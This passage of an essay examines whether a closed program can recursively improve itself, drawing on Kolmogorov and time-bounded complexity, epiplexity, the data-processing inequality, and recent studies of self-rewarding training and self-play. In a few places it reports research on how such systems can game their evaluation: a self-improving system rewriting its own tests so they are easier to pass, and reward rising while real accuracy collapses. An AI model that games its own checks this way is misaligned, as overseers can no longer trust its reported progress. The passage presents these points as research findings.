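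A universal predictor does exist if it may sometimes decline to answer. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016), in *Universal probability-free prediction*, represent a law of nature by a program that lists the observations the law forbids. If the law forbids a 0 in some situation, it predicts a 1. If it forbids neither 0 nor 1, it makes no prediction. A prediction system is a numbered list of such laws. Someone willing to accept N mistakes uses the first N laws. Every mistake refutes at least one of these laws, so they can make at most N mistakes.

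Vovk and Pavlovic construct a single system that does as well as any other, except that it may need a constant multiple of the mistakes. For example, the universal system needs 83 permitted mistakes to match what the third system in their enumeration predicts with 10. Inverting its predictions doesn't defeat it the way it defeats Legg's predictors. An opponent who always supplies a forbidden digit will refute all N laws, after which the system makes no more predictions and so no more mistakes. The opponent may not even be able to tell what the system predicts, because a program might take years to list a forbidden digit. These freedoms make a universal system possible, but they make it much less useful than a predictor that has to give an answer.

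### The halting-problem exchange of 2008

Commenters on *Complexity and Intelligence* also discussed the difference between what a short program could do and what anyone could get it to do. Yudkowsky was attacking the halting-problem version of the program-size argument there, which starts from a theorem much like Legg's and infers that a solver will be able to settle more cases if it becomes more complex.

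Yudkowsky called this inference a non sequitur, because complexity is necessary for a powerful solver but not sufficient. Similarly, everyone who can lift 200 kilograms weighs more than 40, but putting on weight doesn't make a person strong. For the same reason, Legg's theorem doesn't show that making a predictor more complex will make it better.

He went on to say that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states could settle the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. (A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, and its states are roughly the lines of its program.) A commenter replied that such machines do exist, and described how one would work:

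1. Obtain a number k that is at least as large as the longest running time of any halting machine with up to 400 states.
2. Run the machine in question for k steps.
3. If it has stopped by then, answer that it halts. Otherwise, answer that it never will.

The answer is always correct, since a machine that is still running after k steps has outlasted every machine of its size that halts. The longest running time among those halting machines is the busy beaver number BB(400). The computer scientist Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that a program able to compute numbers that grow as fast as the busy beaver numbers could be used to solve the halting problem. Another reader therefore objected that the first step is impossible.

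But the solver can find BB(400) by storing a copy of the slowest halting machine of size up to 400, running it, and counting the steps. If size means program length in bits, that machine takes at most 400 bits to store, and the instructions for running it and counting take a fixed number more. If those instructions take fewer than 100 bits, a 500-bit program can decide, for every program of up to 400 bits, whether it halts.

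A third reader pointed out, and the commenter agreed, that this doesn't carry over directly to Turing machines measured in states. A Turing machine can't read its own table of states the way a stored program can read its own code, so storing the slowest machine takes more states than that machine has. By a known result, fewer than 3N + 6 states are enough to print a number at least as large as BB(N). For N = 100 that is fewer than 306 states, so a 500-state machine has plenty left for the rest of the solver and can settle the halting problem for all 100-state machines. Yudkowsky had thought it incredible that this could be done even for 50-state machines.

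Yudkowsky accepted the correction. When he was asked what probability he'd had in mind, he said he was glad he hadn't written one down, and guessed it would have been about 1 per cent. But he added that even a superintelligence able to perform any finite computation could not obtain that particular machine, by thinking or by observing the world, unless its method of reasoning was bound to make a mistake at some point.

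The exception in that last clause matters for self-improvement. Suppose the n-th program in a closed chain answers "never halts" for any program still running after n steps, and writes the next program in the chain by raising n by one. The early programs give many wrong answers. Once n reaches BB(400), every program in the chain from then on is right about all programs of up to 400 bits. The same later becomes true for 500 bits, then 600, and so on without end. On this scale a closed chain can improve forever, because K(n) grows along with n. But reaching 400 bits takes BB(400) generations, a number much too large to write out, and no general test can determine when the chain has got there.

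## What program size leaves out: running time

K depends only on the length of a program, not on how many steps the program takes. It therefore doesn't reflect whether a better program arrives soon or only after BB(400) generations, which is longer than anyone could wait.

A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* sees this as a central flaw in Troynikov's argument. The commenter's example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The source code for AlphaZero after one game of self-play and after 10²⁰ games is the same apart from about four characters that give the number of games, so the two versions have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. This assumes that any random choices come from a pseudorandom generator inside the program, which keeps the system closed. But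 the second version is far better at Go when there isn't time to run 10²⁰ games before the first move.

The commenter chose 10²⁰ for effect. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At that rate, 10²⁰ games would take about 170 billion years. But the same point holds for real training runs. AlphaGo Zero needed 21 days to overtake AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten 60 of the world's top players. If its random choices were pseudorandom, a description of the 21-day version would be hardly any longer than one of the one-day version.

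### A successor that its maker could have simulated

One could answer, much as Yampolskiy's proof does, that the successor adds nothing, because a machine can build only what it could also have simulated. On this view, if AI₁ builds AI₂ and AI₂ does X, then AI₁ did X. The commenter agrees that this is true in a sense, but finds it a strange description, because AI₂ now exists and can be used.

Suppose AI₁ takes a year to write AI₂, and AI₂ then answers any question in one second. Writing AI₂ once and using it to answer a thousand questions takes a year and 17 minutes. If AI₁ instead wrote AI₂ from scratch for each question, the same questions would take a thousand years. AI₁ could avoid the repetition by keeping AI₂ in memory and running it for each question, but then it has built AI₂, and the objection is only about what to call the result.

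Some improvements change K little or not at all. The commenter mentions an AI that rewrites its low-level code to run faster. The new version makes the same predictions as the old one, so the complexity of the function and the loss stay the same. An AI that starts a million copies of itself, all working together, adds little more than the 20 bits it takes to write the number 1,000,000. A third example is an AI that works out the consequences of what it already knows. Someone who learns the axioms of mathematics doesn't immediately know every theorem, although a short program could eventually print them all.

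### Complexity within a time limit

Time-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object within a stated number of steps:

Kᵗ(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x within t steps }

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies how Kᵗ(x) falls as the time limit rises. The fastest program that produces x usually contains x and prints it, so with a tight limit Kᵗ(x) is about the length of x. With more time, shorter programs can finish, and Kᵗ(x) eventually drops to K(x). If it keeps dropping even at very large limits, x is "logically deep", a term from the physicist Charles Bennett. A record of coin flips is almost certainly not deep, because no program much shorter than the record prints it, however long it runs.

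Unlike K, time-bounded complexity is computable, because a program can run every candidate for t steps and ignore any that haven't finished. This is rarely practical, since even a 1,000-bit string has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

Suppose a 10,000-bit program trains a neural network without outside data. It runs for 2⁶⁰ steps and writes out 10⁸ bits of weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the training takes about 37 years.

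| Time allowed | At a billion steps per second | Complexity of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ steps | 18 minutes | at most about 10⁸ bits, and possibly close to that |
| Slightly over 2⁶⁰ steps | 37 years | at most about 10,000 bits |
| Unlimited | no limit | at most about 10,000 bits |

The "possibly" is there because a faster method might produce the same weights, or the weights might contain a pattern that a short, fast program can reproduce. It is generally infeasible to rule out these possibilities for a particular network.

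But long computation can raise time-bounded complexity, and this is easy to prove. Suppose a program runs every program shorter than 1,000 bits for 2⁴⁰ steps, then prints the first 1,000-bit string that none of them has printed. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such programs, so at least one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings is left over. Its complexity within 2⁴⁰ steps is at least 1,000 bits. The program that found it might need only 300 bits, since the numbers 1,000 and 2⁴⁰ take few bits to write. That program would take about 2¹⁰⁴⁰ steps, more than any real computer could carry out, but it receives no information from outside.

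Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past drops in complexity help predict further ones. This matters for a self-improving system because it has to decide what to study before spending the computing time. They prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the gap since the last one. They report the same trend in experiments on three simple systems that can each carry out any computation, including the minimal programming language Brainfuck. A search that has recently found a shorter description is therefore more likely to find another than one that has gone a long time without finding any.

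### The two premises under a time limit

Troynikov's argument needs two premises about the same measure of complexity. The first is that a better predictor must be more complex, and the second is that no program can write a predictor more complex than itself.

The best support for the first premise is the theorem that powerful general predictors must be long. Legg notes that the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity takes running time into account, as long as inverting a single digit takes little computation. If a predictor takes a billion steps to predict the next digit, a program that runs it and outputs the opposite digit takes only a few more steps. So every fast predictor fails on some sequence that a program of about the same length can generate at about the same speed.

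Legg's 500-bit predictor is far slower than the programs whose sequences it learns, so it doesn't qualify as an exception under a time limit that applies to both.

The second premise relied on the non-growth bound, whose proof describes p₂ as "rebuild p₁, run it, and output what it writes". With a time limit, this description is valid only if p₁ finishes in time. If p₁ takes s steps to write p₂, then, apart from some overhead in running time,

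Kᵗ⁺ˢ(p₂) ≤ Kᵗ(p₁) + c

In the training example, s is 2⁶⁰, so the inequality limits the complexity of the weights only when the time allowed is more than 2⁶⁰ steps. Their complexity within 2⁴⁰ steps may be ten thousand times that of the program that wrote them.

| | A more powerful general predictor must be more complex | No program can write something more complex than itself |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | True (Legg's theorem) | True, up to a constant |
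| Less time than the writing took | True | False |

A closed chain of successors has a ceiling when time is unlimited, because both premises then hold. With a time limit, the second premise fails, so there is no contradiction and no ceiling. A closed program can run for a long time and write a fast successor whose time-bounded complexity is much higher than its own.

Legg's theorem is about infinite sequences, so a finite delay doesn't change which sequences a program counts as learning. Suppose a program may spend 2⁴⁰ steps on each digit. The 10,000-bit training program could answer 0 for roughly the first million digits while it trains the network in the background, then use the finished network. This adds at most about a million mistakes, which Legg's definition allows, so the program learns every sequence that the finished network learns. At 18 minutes per digit, those first million answers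 take the same 37 years.

The delay does matter if the test ends before the training does. Suppose a predictor has 2⁴⁰ steps in total to predict a million digits. Inverting its answers still gives a sequence on which it is wrong every time, and a program about as long as the predictor can generate that sequence in only slightly more time. But the training program cannot finish within that limit, while a successor with the weights already in its code can use them from the first digit.

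### Structure and apparent randomness

Time-bounded complexity doesn't distinguish a trained network from random bits. The weights in the example might have about the same complexity within 2⁴⁰ steps as a hundred million coin flips, though the flips contain nothing to learn. To separate learnable structure from randomness, Finzi and colleagues introduced *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity".

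Their definition starts with a random source of data X and a time limit T. Consider all programs that can, within T steps, both calculate the probability of any possible dataset and generate samples with those probabilities. Among them, let P* be the one that minimizes the length of the program plus its expected log loss on the data:

P* = arg min { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the length of this best program. It measures the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract. The *time-bounded entropy* is the expected log loss of P* on the data, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

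Suppose, for example, that a short program turns 40 random bits into a million bits of data in about a million (2²⁰) steps. The table gives three models of this data, with invented figures:

| Model | Length of program | Expected loss | Total | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin flip | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,100 bits | 2²⁰ |
| Knows many recurring patterns | 50,000 bits | 600,000 bits | 650,000 bits | 2³⁵ |
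| Tries all 2⁴⁰ starting values | 900 bits | 40 bits | 940 bits | 2⁶⁰ |

With a limit of 2⁴⁰ steps, the third model is too slow and the second has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000 bits. If the limit rises above 2⁶⁰ steps, the third model has the lowest total, and the epiplexity drops to 900 bits. The observer with less computing time needs a much longer program and still predicts worse.

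If the data contained no patterns a fast program could use, the first model would win under the lower limit. Pseudorandom generators are designed to produce such data. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a secure generator stretches k random bits into n bits, an observer limited to polynomial time finds a time-bounded entropy of almost n and an epiplexity of almost zero. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

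The same output has low time-bounded complexity, at most about k bits, because a short, fast program can print it from the k starting bits. An observer who sees only the output doesn't have those bits and can't find them in the time available. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are defined for this observer, who has to predict the data without being told how they were produced.

The theorem about generators shows that a deterministic process can create apparent randomness, but self-improvement would require such a process to create structure. Finzi and colleagues prove much less about structure. Assuming again that secure cryptography is possible, they show that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with the length of the data, which they call a very modest amount. They also conjecture that the length of a program sets no general limit on the epiplexity of its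 output. Most of their evidence that computation can create structure therefore comes from experiments.

### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each has learned from the data. File size would be a poor estimate because the weights take up a lot of space, much of which may hold nothing learned from the data.

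Their simpler method uses the loss during training. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's current predictions, which takes as many bits as the network's log loss on that token. Both then train their networks on the token and move to the next. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the same trained network as the sender, so the bits sent describe the data and the network together. Subtracting the number of bits it would take to encode the same data with the trained network gives an estimate of the bits needed to describe the network alone.

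On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is 3 million bits. If the pattern is simple and the same drop takes a thousand tokens, the area is 3,000 bits. If the data are random coin flips, the loss never falls, so the area is zero.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why this method is not rigorous. First, both totals are upper limits on the true complexities, and the difference between two upper limits needn't be an upper limit on the true difference. Second, the rule that justifies the subtraction holds for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity but not for the time-bounded kind, so a program of the estimated length might exist but take too long to run.

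Their second method avoids these problems. A "student" network trains on samples from a "teacher" network, and encoding each sample takes roughly as many bits as the gap between the two networks' predictions. The total is the length of an actual code for the student, with a known running time. This method is typically two to ten times slower than the loss-curve method. The loss-curve estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

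### Experiments on deterministic processes

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules, and specifying one takes 8 bits. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with one to nine layers to predict what a row of 64 cells becomes after 48 steps. They estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for 100 million cells of output.

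| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then stops | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Doesn't fall | Low | High |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

The programs that generate the three datasets are almost the same length and run for the same number of steps, but only the rule 54 data contained much that the transformers could learn. A process can therefore compute a lot without producing anything useful to a learner.

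These results depend heavily on the use of transformers. Epiplexity is defined as the length of the best program of any kind that runs within the time limit. A program that applies the rule 48 times to 64 cells predicts perfectly for all three rules and makes only 3,072 cell updates, less work than a transformer does on one example. Under the definition, all three datasets therefore have an epiplexity of perhaps a few hundred bits and almost no time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture as a source of error but expect such errors to leave most of their results qualitatively unchanged. They also allow for a version of the definition that covers only the models a given training method can reach, and the automaton results fit that version much better.

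They did test what happens when a transformer can simulate the steps. For rule 54, some models predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others predicted it in 16 stages of four steps each. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as they grew. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning to recognise moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the staged models suddenly became the better choice, and both the total description length and the epiplexity fell sharply. The staged models had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. As with the thrown ball, the better predictor was the simpler one, but finding it took more computing power.

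In another experiment, the transformer had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, the lowest possible value. The computing power needed to reach it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the model tried every combination of hidden values and discarded those that didn't fit. The estimated epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells. A good predictor has to infer the hidden cells, which the program that generated the data never does, so the predictor may need methods that the program doesn't contain.

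Finzi and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain where the information in AlphaZero's network comes from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, but the network has tens of millions of parameters. With enough computing time, a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game. No real computer can do that, so a player that has to move within minutes needs a large store of knowledge about positions. Self-play is a way of computing that knowledge in advance. The number of parameters is only a loose guide to the amount of knowledge, since the stored weights can take up far more space than the information in them requires.

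### Whether more structure means better performance

Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. It measures how much structure a model has extracted, and that structure may be irrelevant to the task. Rule 54 also shows that a model with lower epiplexity can predict its own training data better than a model with higher epiplexity.

They tested the connection on records of chess games. One set of models saw the moves first and then the final position, which follows from the moves by a simple procedure. Another set saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two sets did equally well on hard chess puzzles, but the models that had seen the position first were clearly more accurate at judging which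 side was ahead and by how much.

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) tests the "largely untested" idea that high-epiplexity data leads to better performance on new tasks. Two of the five authors, Qiu and Wilson, also worked on the original paper, so the test is not independent. The team trained a separate language model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of text, and scored the models on seven standard tests. Estimated epiplexity correlated with the average score at 0.88. With only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

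Su and colleagues also built a method that selects training data for high epiplexity during training. On a newer and more balanced collection of text, models with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 43.3 per cent on ten tests, compared with 42.8 per cent using ADO, the best existing method, and 42.2 per cent with no selection. For models a tenth of that size, the lead over ADO was 0.1 points, less than the variation between training runs.

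They moved to the newer collection because of a problem with the Pile. A model trained only on the Pile's largest part, text from the web, did better than one trained on data chosen by ADO, a method that favours text on which the loss is falling fastest. The amount of web text each selection method picked mostly predicted its score. This weakens earlier evidence from Finzi and colleagues, who had pointed out that ADO chose data from the Pile with higher epiplexity and produced better models. ADO's advantage there may have come from how much web text it chose.

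## What information from outside the program adds

A program that runs longer can work out more from what it contains, but it can't work out the result of a fair coin flip hidden in another room. If you don't know the result, you can't write a successor that knows it either. According to one of Troynikov's critics, the true point at the core of his argument is that some facts about the world have to be observed, however intelligent the successor is.

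A predictor written before ten fair coin flips has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing them all correctly, however long the predictor is. Its expected log loss is at least 1 bit per flip, and higher if it gives heads and tails unequal probabilities. A program could write 1,024 successors, one for each possible sequence of results, but selecting the right one would require ten bits of information from outside the program.

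### The bound for a program that reads data

Now let p₁ read some data D before it writes p₂. Let K(D | p₁) be the length of the shortest program that prints D when it receives p₁ as input. To describe p₂, we can describe p₁, describe D with the help of p₁, and add a fixed instruction to run p₁ on D and output what it writes:

K(p₂) ≤ K(p₁) + K(D | p₁) + c

(This uses the prefix version of K.) Without data, the middle term disappears into the constant and leaves the original non-growth bound.

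The middle term counts only what is new to p₁. A million coin flips almost certainly add about a million bits. The first million binary digits of π add at most about a thousand bits, because a program of about a thousand bits can compute them. A copy of p₁'s own source code adds almost nothing.

If p₁ is a predictor, the middle term is at most about p₁'s total log loss on the data, because p₁ can compress the data to about that many bits. For example, if p₁'s log loss averages 5 bits per word on a billion words of text, the text raises the bound by at most about 5 billion bits. Data that p₁ already predicts well raise the bound very little.

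The bound on a successor's complexity rises just as much for useless data as for useful data. A 10,000-bit seed might read either a million bits of star positions, compressed as far as possible, or a million coin flips. In both cases the bound rises to about 1,010,000 bits. The star positions let the successor predict where a telescope will find a star, but the coin flips don't help it predict anything new. Random bits could contain something useful by luck, but the chance that 40 flips match a particular 40-bit string is about one in a trillion. Random bits can also help a search by suggesting candidates, though a pseudorandom generator inside the program usually does this equally well.

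Another critic asked whether Troynikov meant the complexity of the program alone or of the program and its data together. An interpreter has a fixed complexity, yet it can run a program of any complexity supplied as data. If a seed program can read outside data, we can predict little about what it will eventually do from its own complexity, so the argument has to exclude outside information, as Mahoney did explicitly.

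### New facts, consequences and unread data

A program can also improve without learning any new facts about the world:

| What the program gains | Example | Can a closed system gain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that someone must observe | The result of a hidden coin flip | No, except by luck |
| Consequences of what it already holds | A proof that follows from its axioms | Yes, if it has enough time |
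| Data that exist but that it hasn't read | Videos on the internet, or an unused table in its own code | Only if the data are already inside it |

The critic who raised the coin flip thinks people who expect recursive self-improvement have the last two in mind. When the critic was writing, no AI had watched all of YouTube, which the critic put at 100,000 years of video. An AI could become far more capable by taking in more data and drawing more conclusions from it, without deducing the result of a coin flip it hasn't seen.

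Zenil and colleagues calculate how much a reader learns from partly read data. A record lists n positions, one of which holds a 1 while the rest hold 0, and every position is equally likely to hold the 1. After reading b positions, the reader has on average learned

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits

about where the 1 is. With 1,024 positions, the whole record contains 10 bits of information about the location. A reader who checks one position learns about 0.01 bits on average, and one who checks half of them learns 5.5. The record stays the same throughout, and only the amount that the reader can use increases.

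The same holds for computation. A program that searches longer or tries new representations may find a pattern in data it already had. Zenil and colleagues call such a program computationally open-ended, and one that obtains new measurements empirically open. A closed system can be computationally open-ended but not empirically open.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has its own version of the coin-flip point. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. The data-processing inequality concerns any Z that a process produces from Y alone, possibly with the help of random choices unrelated to X:

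I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose one coin lands heads nine times in ten and another lands heads one time in ten. Someone picks one at random, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. A single flip provides 0.53 bits of information about the choice. A program could copy the result a million times, train a network on the copies and have the network write a report, but the report would contain at most 0.53 bits about which coin it was. Flipping the coin again would raise the total to 0.74 bits.

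The non-growth bound limits the complexity of a particular output, whatever the output is about. The data-processing inequality limits the average information an output carries about a particular unknown, and it has no additive constant. Neither accounts for running time.

The inequality doesn't prevent a program from finding answers that follow from information it already has, as the best chess moves follow from the rules. Zenil and colleagues make a similar point about choosing between methods. A theorem prover and a statistical model working from the same observations are subject to the same limit, but one may discover far more than the other in the time available.

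### Training on one's own output

Language models can produce unlimited text, so it is tempting to have a model write the training data for its successor. Zenil and colleagues argue that this loop, on its own, has no direction of improvement. Let Q be the model's probability distribution over texts and R the successor's. The successor's expected log loss on texts that the model generates is

E[log₂ 1/R(X)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

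H(Q) is the entropy of the model's output, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far R is from Q and equals zero only when they are identical. The successor therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by copying the model exactly.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, but the model gives heads a probability of 0.7, so 70 per cent of the flips it generates are heads. On those generated flips, a successor that also gives 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits per flip, while one that gives the correct 0.9 has an average loss of 1.10. Training on the model's output would therefore push the better successor back towards 0.7.

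Finite samples also reduce diversity. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, the chance that two samples differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 1,000 samples each time, about 37 per cent of the original diversity remains after 1,000 generations. Zenil and colleagues point out that this describes plain resampling, and that real training can behave quite differently.

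Outside data can correct the errors even if its share of the data shrinks towards zero. In a simple model, each generation mixes the previous distribution with the true one. If the true distribution makes up half of the first mixture, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, a hundredth of the original error is left after 99 generations, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, more than half of the original error remains however many generations follow.

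To improve, the loop needs a test other than agreement with the model's own output. This test can be an experiment, a proof checker, the winning condition of a game, or the measured running time of a program. A proposal that the model rates highly can still fail any of these. Zenil and colleagues see a harder problem in general self-improvement, because the tests may also have to improve, and a system that rewrites its own tests can make them easier to pass.

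Zenil and colleagues don't consider chess self-play a closed loop, because the rules determine who wins regardless of what the model predicts. But a short program can contain those rules, so a self-play program with pseudorandom moves can still be a closed system in the sense of the non-growth bound. So can a program that contains its own proof checker. Zenil and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't show that these closed systems can't improve. By contrast, an experiment or a timing on real hardware brings in information that the program didn't have.

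They also ran a small test with 48 binary sequences from their collection of 11,250 generators. A program saw eight digits of a sequence, then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. The only difference between the three versions was where the added digits came from:

| Source of each added digit | Later digits predicted correctly | Generators identified |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
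| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The true sequence, where the program was least certain | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement was no sign of progress. But the result was nearly inevitable, because singling out one of 11,250 generators takes about 13.5 bits, and the program that relied on its own predictions never had more than the original 8 bits from the true sequence. The others ended with up to 22. The true digits are simply more data, although Zenil and colleagues describe them as independent verification. We can learn little from the test about proof checkers, which can reject wrong answers without adding new facts.

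Zenil and colleagues make a more modest claim in the text of their paper than in its subtitle, which says that self-improvement and the Singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". They call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". By symbolic model synthesis they mean building explicit mechanisms, such as programs or equations, and testing what follows from them. A neural network that did this would qualify. They don't claim that all self-training leads to collapse, and they give no date or probability for artificial general intelligence. They say a system would count against their thesis if it only imitated its own output, with no independent tests and no explicit mechanisms, but kept making discoveries in different fields that others could confirm.

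### Language models that reward their own answers

Most self-training methods favour some of the model's answers over others, so the proof about exact imitation doesn't cover them.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the model provides its own reward. Reinforcement learning samples answers from a model, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. One way to score answers without knowing the solution is to sample several answers to a problem and treat the most common one as correct. Another is to reward the model for being confident.

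He and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they checked by experiment, the majority-vote reward drives the probability of the initially most common answer towards 1, an effect they call sharpening. A model that starts out giving the right answer 60 per cent of the time therefore moves towards 100 per cent with training. If it instead gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60, its accuracy falls towards zero and its log loss on the right answer grows from 1.32 bits without limit.

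They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, rewards based on the majority vote worked as well as rewards based on the true answers, and sometimes better. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Other self-generated rewards also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and two rewards based on entropy led to repetitive text.

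A separate experiment trained the model on one problem at a time, for 25 problems. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. It went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Training on only 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. In one run, almost all of the majority answers to the 32 problems were wrong, yet the model improved on the competition problems. He and colleagues suggest that so few problems change the model only locally. They had also found that sharpening on one problem can carry over to others, and that this helps on problems where the model already tends to prefer the right answer.

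In preliminary results, the model did better with external rewards and kept improving without the usual collapse. These rewards rely on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a possible exception to this pattern. A reasoning model receives only questions in maths, science and coding, without solutions, a stronger teacher model or tools. It writes candidate solutions, checks them itself and trains on those it accepts, which reportedly improves it further. This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because a model that is better at checking solutions than at producing them can use its checking to produce better ones. However, it risks accepting wrong solutions and learning from them.

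### Training with an exact checker

An exact checker removes that danger. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) used tasks like filling in a spreadsheet column from a user's examples. A four-billion-parameter model was given two examples of how a piece of text should change, and had to write a short program that also worked on examples it hadn't seen. An interpreter ran each program and compared its output with the correct text. The next model trained only on programs that the current one had written and the interpreter had confirmed.

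Before training, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 46.7 per cent of 200 easy tasks. In one training run, the first round raised this share by 6.4 percentage points and the second by 2.3. On 200 harder tasks, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points, too close to show a trend. Strozzi reports that over four training runs the gains slowed as the room for improvement shrank.

With 64 attempts per task instead of eight, the original model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four runs. Strozzi concludes that training made the model more likely to write programs it could already write, but didn't enable it to write new ones. Strozzi acknowledges that four runs are few. The comparison also depends on the number of attempts, because a model that gives every token some probability would eventually write any program by chance. If a model can do in eight attempts what used to take more,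 it has gained speed, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

Strozzi cites earlier studies with conflicting results. Yue and others found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt, but worse when given many. In the ProRL project, however, much longer reinforcement learning improved results at every number of attempts, and the trained model solved problems on which the original had always failed. Strozzi suggests that the length of training and the lack of any reward for exploring unusual programs may explain the difference.

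Strozzi's checker adds hardly any Kolmogorov complexity. The interpreter and the task generator are both short programs. If the random choices come from a pseudorandom generator, the shortest description of the trained model is at most slightly longer than a description of the original model and the training procedure. The model improved by using consequences of information that was already there, which the non-growth bound allows.

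### Self-play and learnable information

A model can also set its own problems, which could in principle become harder as it improves. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such problems also contain more to learn. They used Absolute Zero, a method in which one model both proposes and solves coding problems. The solver must find an input that produces a given output, predict the output for a given input, or work out the program from several input-output pairs.

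Liu and colleagues ran nine rounds with a model of three billion parameters and estimated the epiplexity of the problems from each round, as a measure of how much structure a limited learner could extract from them. The table shows their estimates in thousands of bits, along with the solver's reward on one type of problem:

| Round | Solver's reward (find the input) | Epiplexity (find the input) | Epiplexity (predict the output) | Epiplexity (find the program) |
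|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 49 | 146 | 76 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 49 | 156 | 77 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 49 | 149 | 459 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 163 | 157 | 460 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 50 | 45 | 77 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 178 | 45 | 77 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 181 | 152 | 462 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 183 | 152 | 77 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 49 | 160 | 474 |

The solver's reward rose almost steadily, while the epiplexity jumped up and down. The reward for proposing the same problems fell from −0.15 to −0.46. Liu and colleagues conclude that a rising reward can hide a lack of real learning. They link this to the collapse other researchers have seen in self-play, where the model starts to propose trivial problems, such as a function that returns its input.

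The jumps may come partly from the measurement method. For each type of problem, the estimates cluster around a low level and a level three to six times higher, with nothing in between. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the problems for several passes and took the estimate from whichever pass gave the shortest total description. A small change in the problems could change which pass was chosen and multiply the estimate, even if the amount of structure hardly changed. Liu and colleagues describe the experiments as small and diagnostic, and warn that epiplexity is not yet widely validated and that learnable structure may be useless for a given task.

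They also argue that self-play without outside input can use only the information already in the system, though it can turn some of what looked like noise into structure that the model can learn. They propose that the system look for outside documents that address its current weaknesses, while its capacity grows and its ability to set problems keeps pace with its ability to solve them. Their two experiments don't test this design.

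### How open real AI research is

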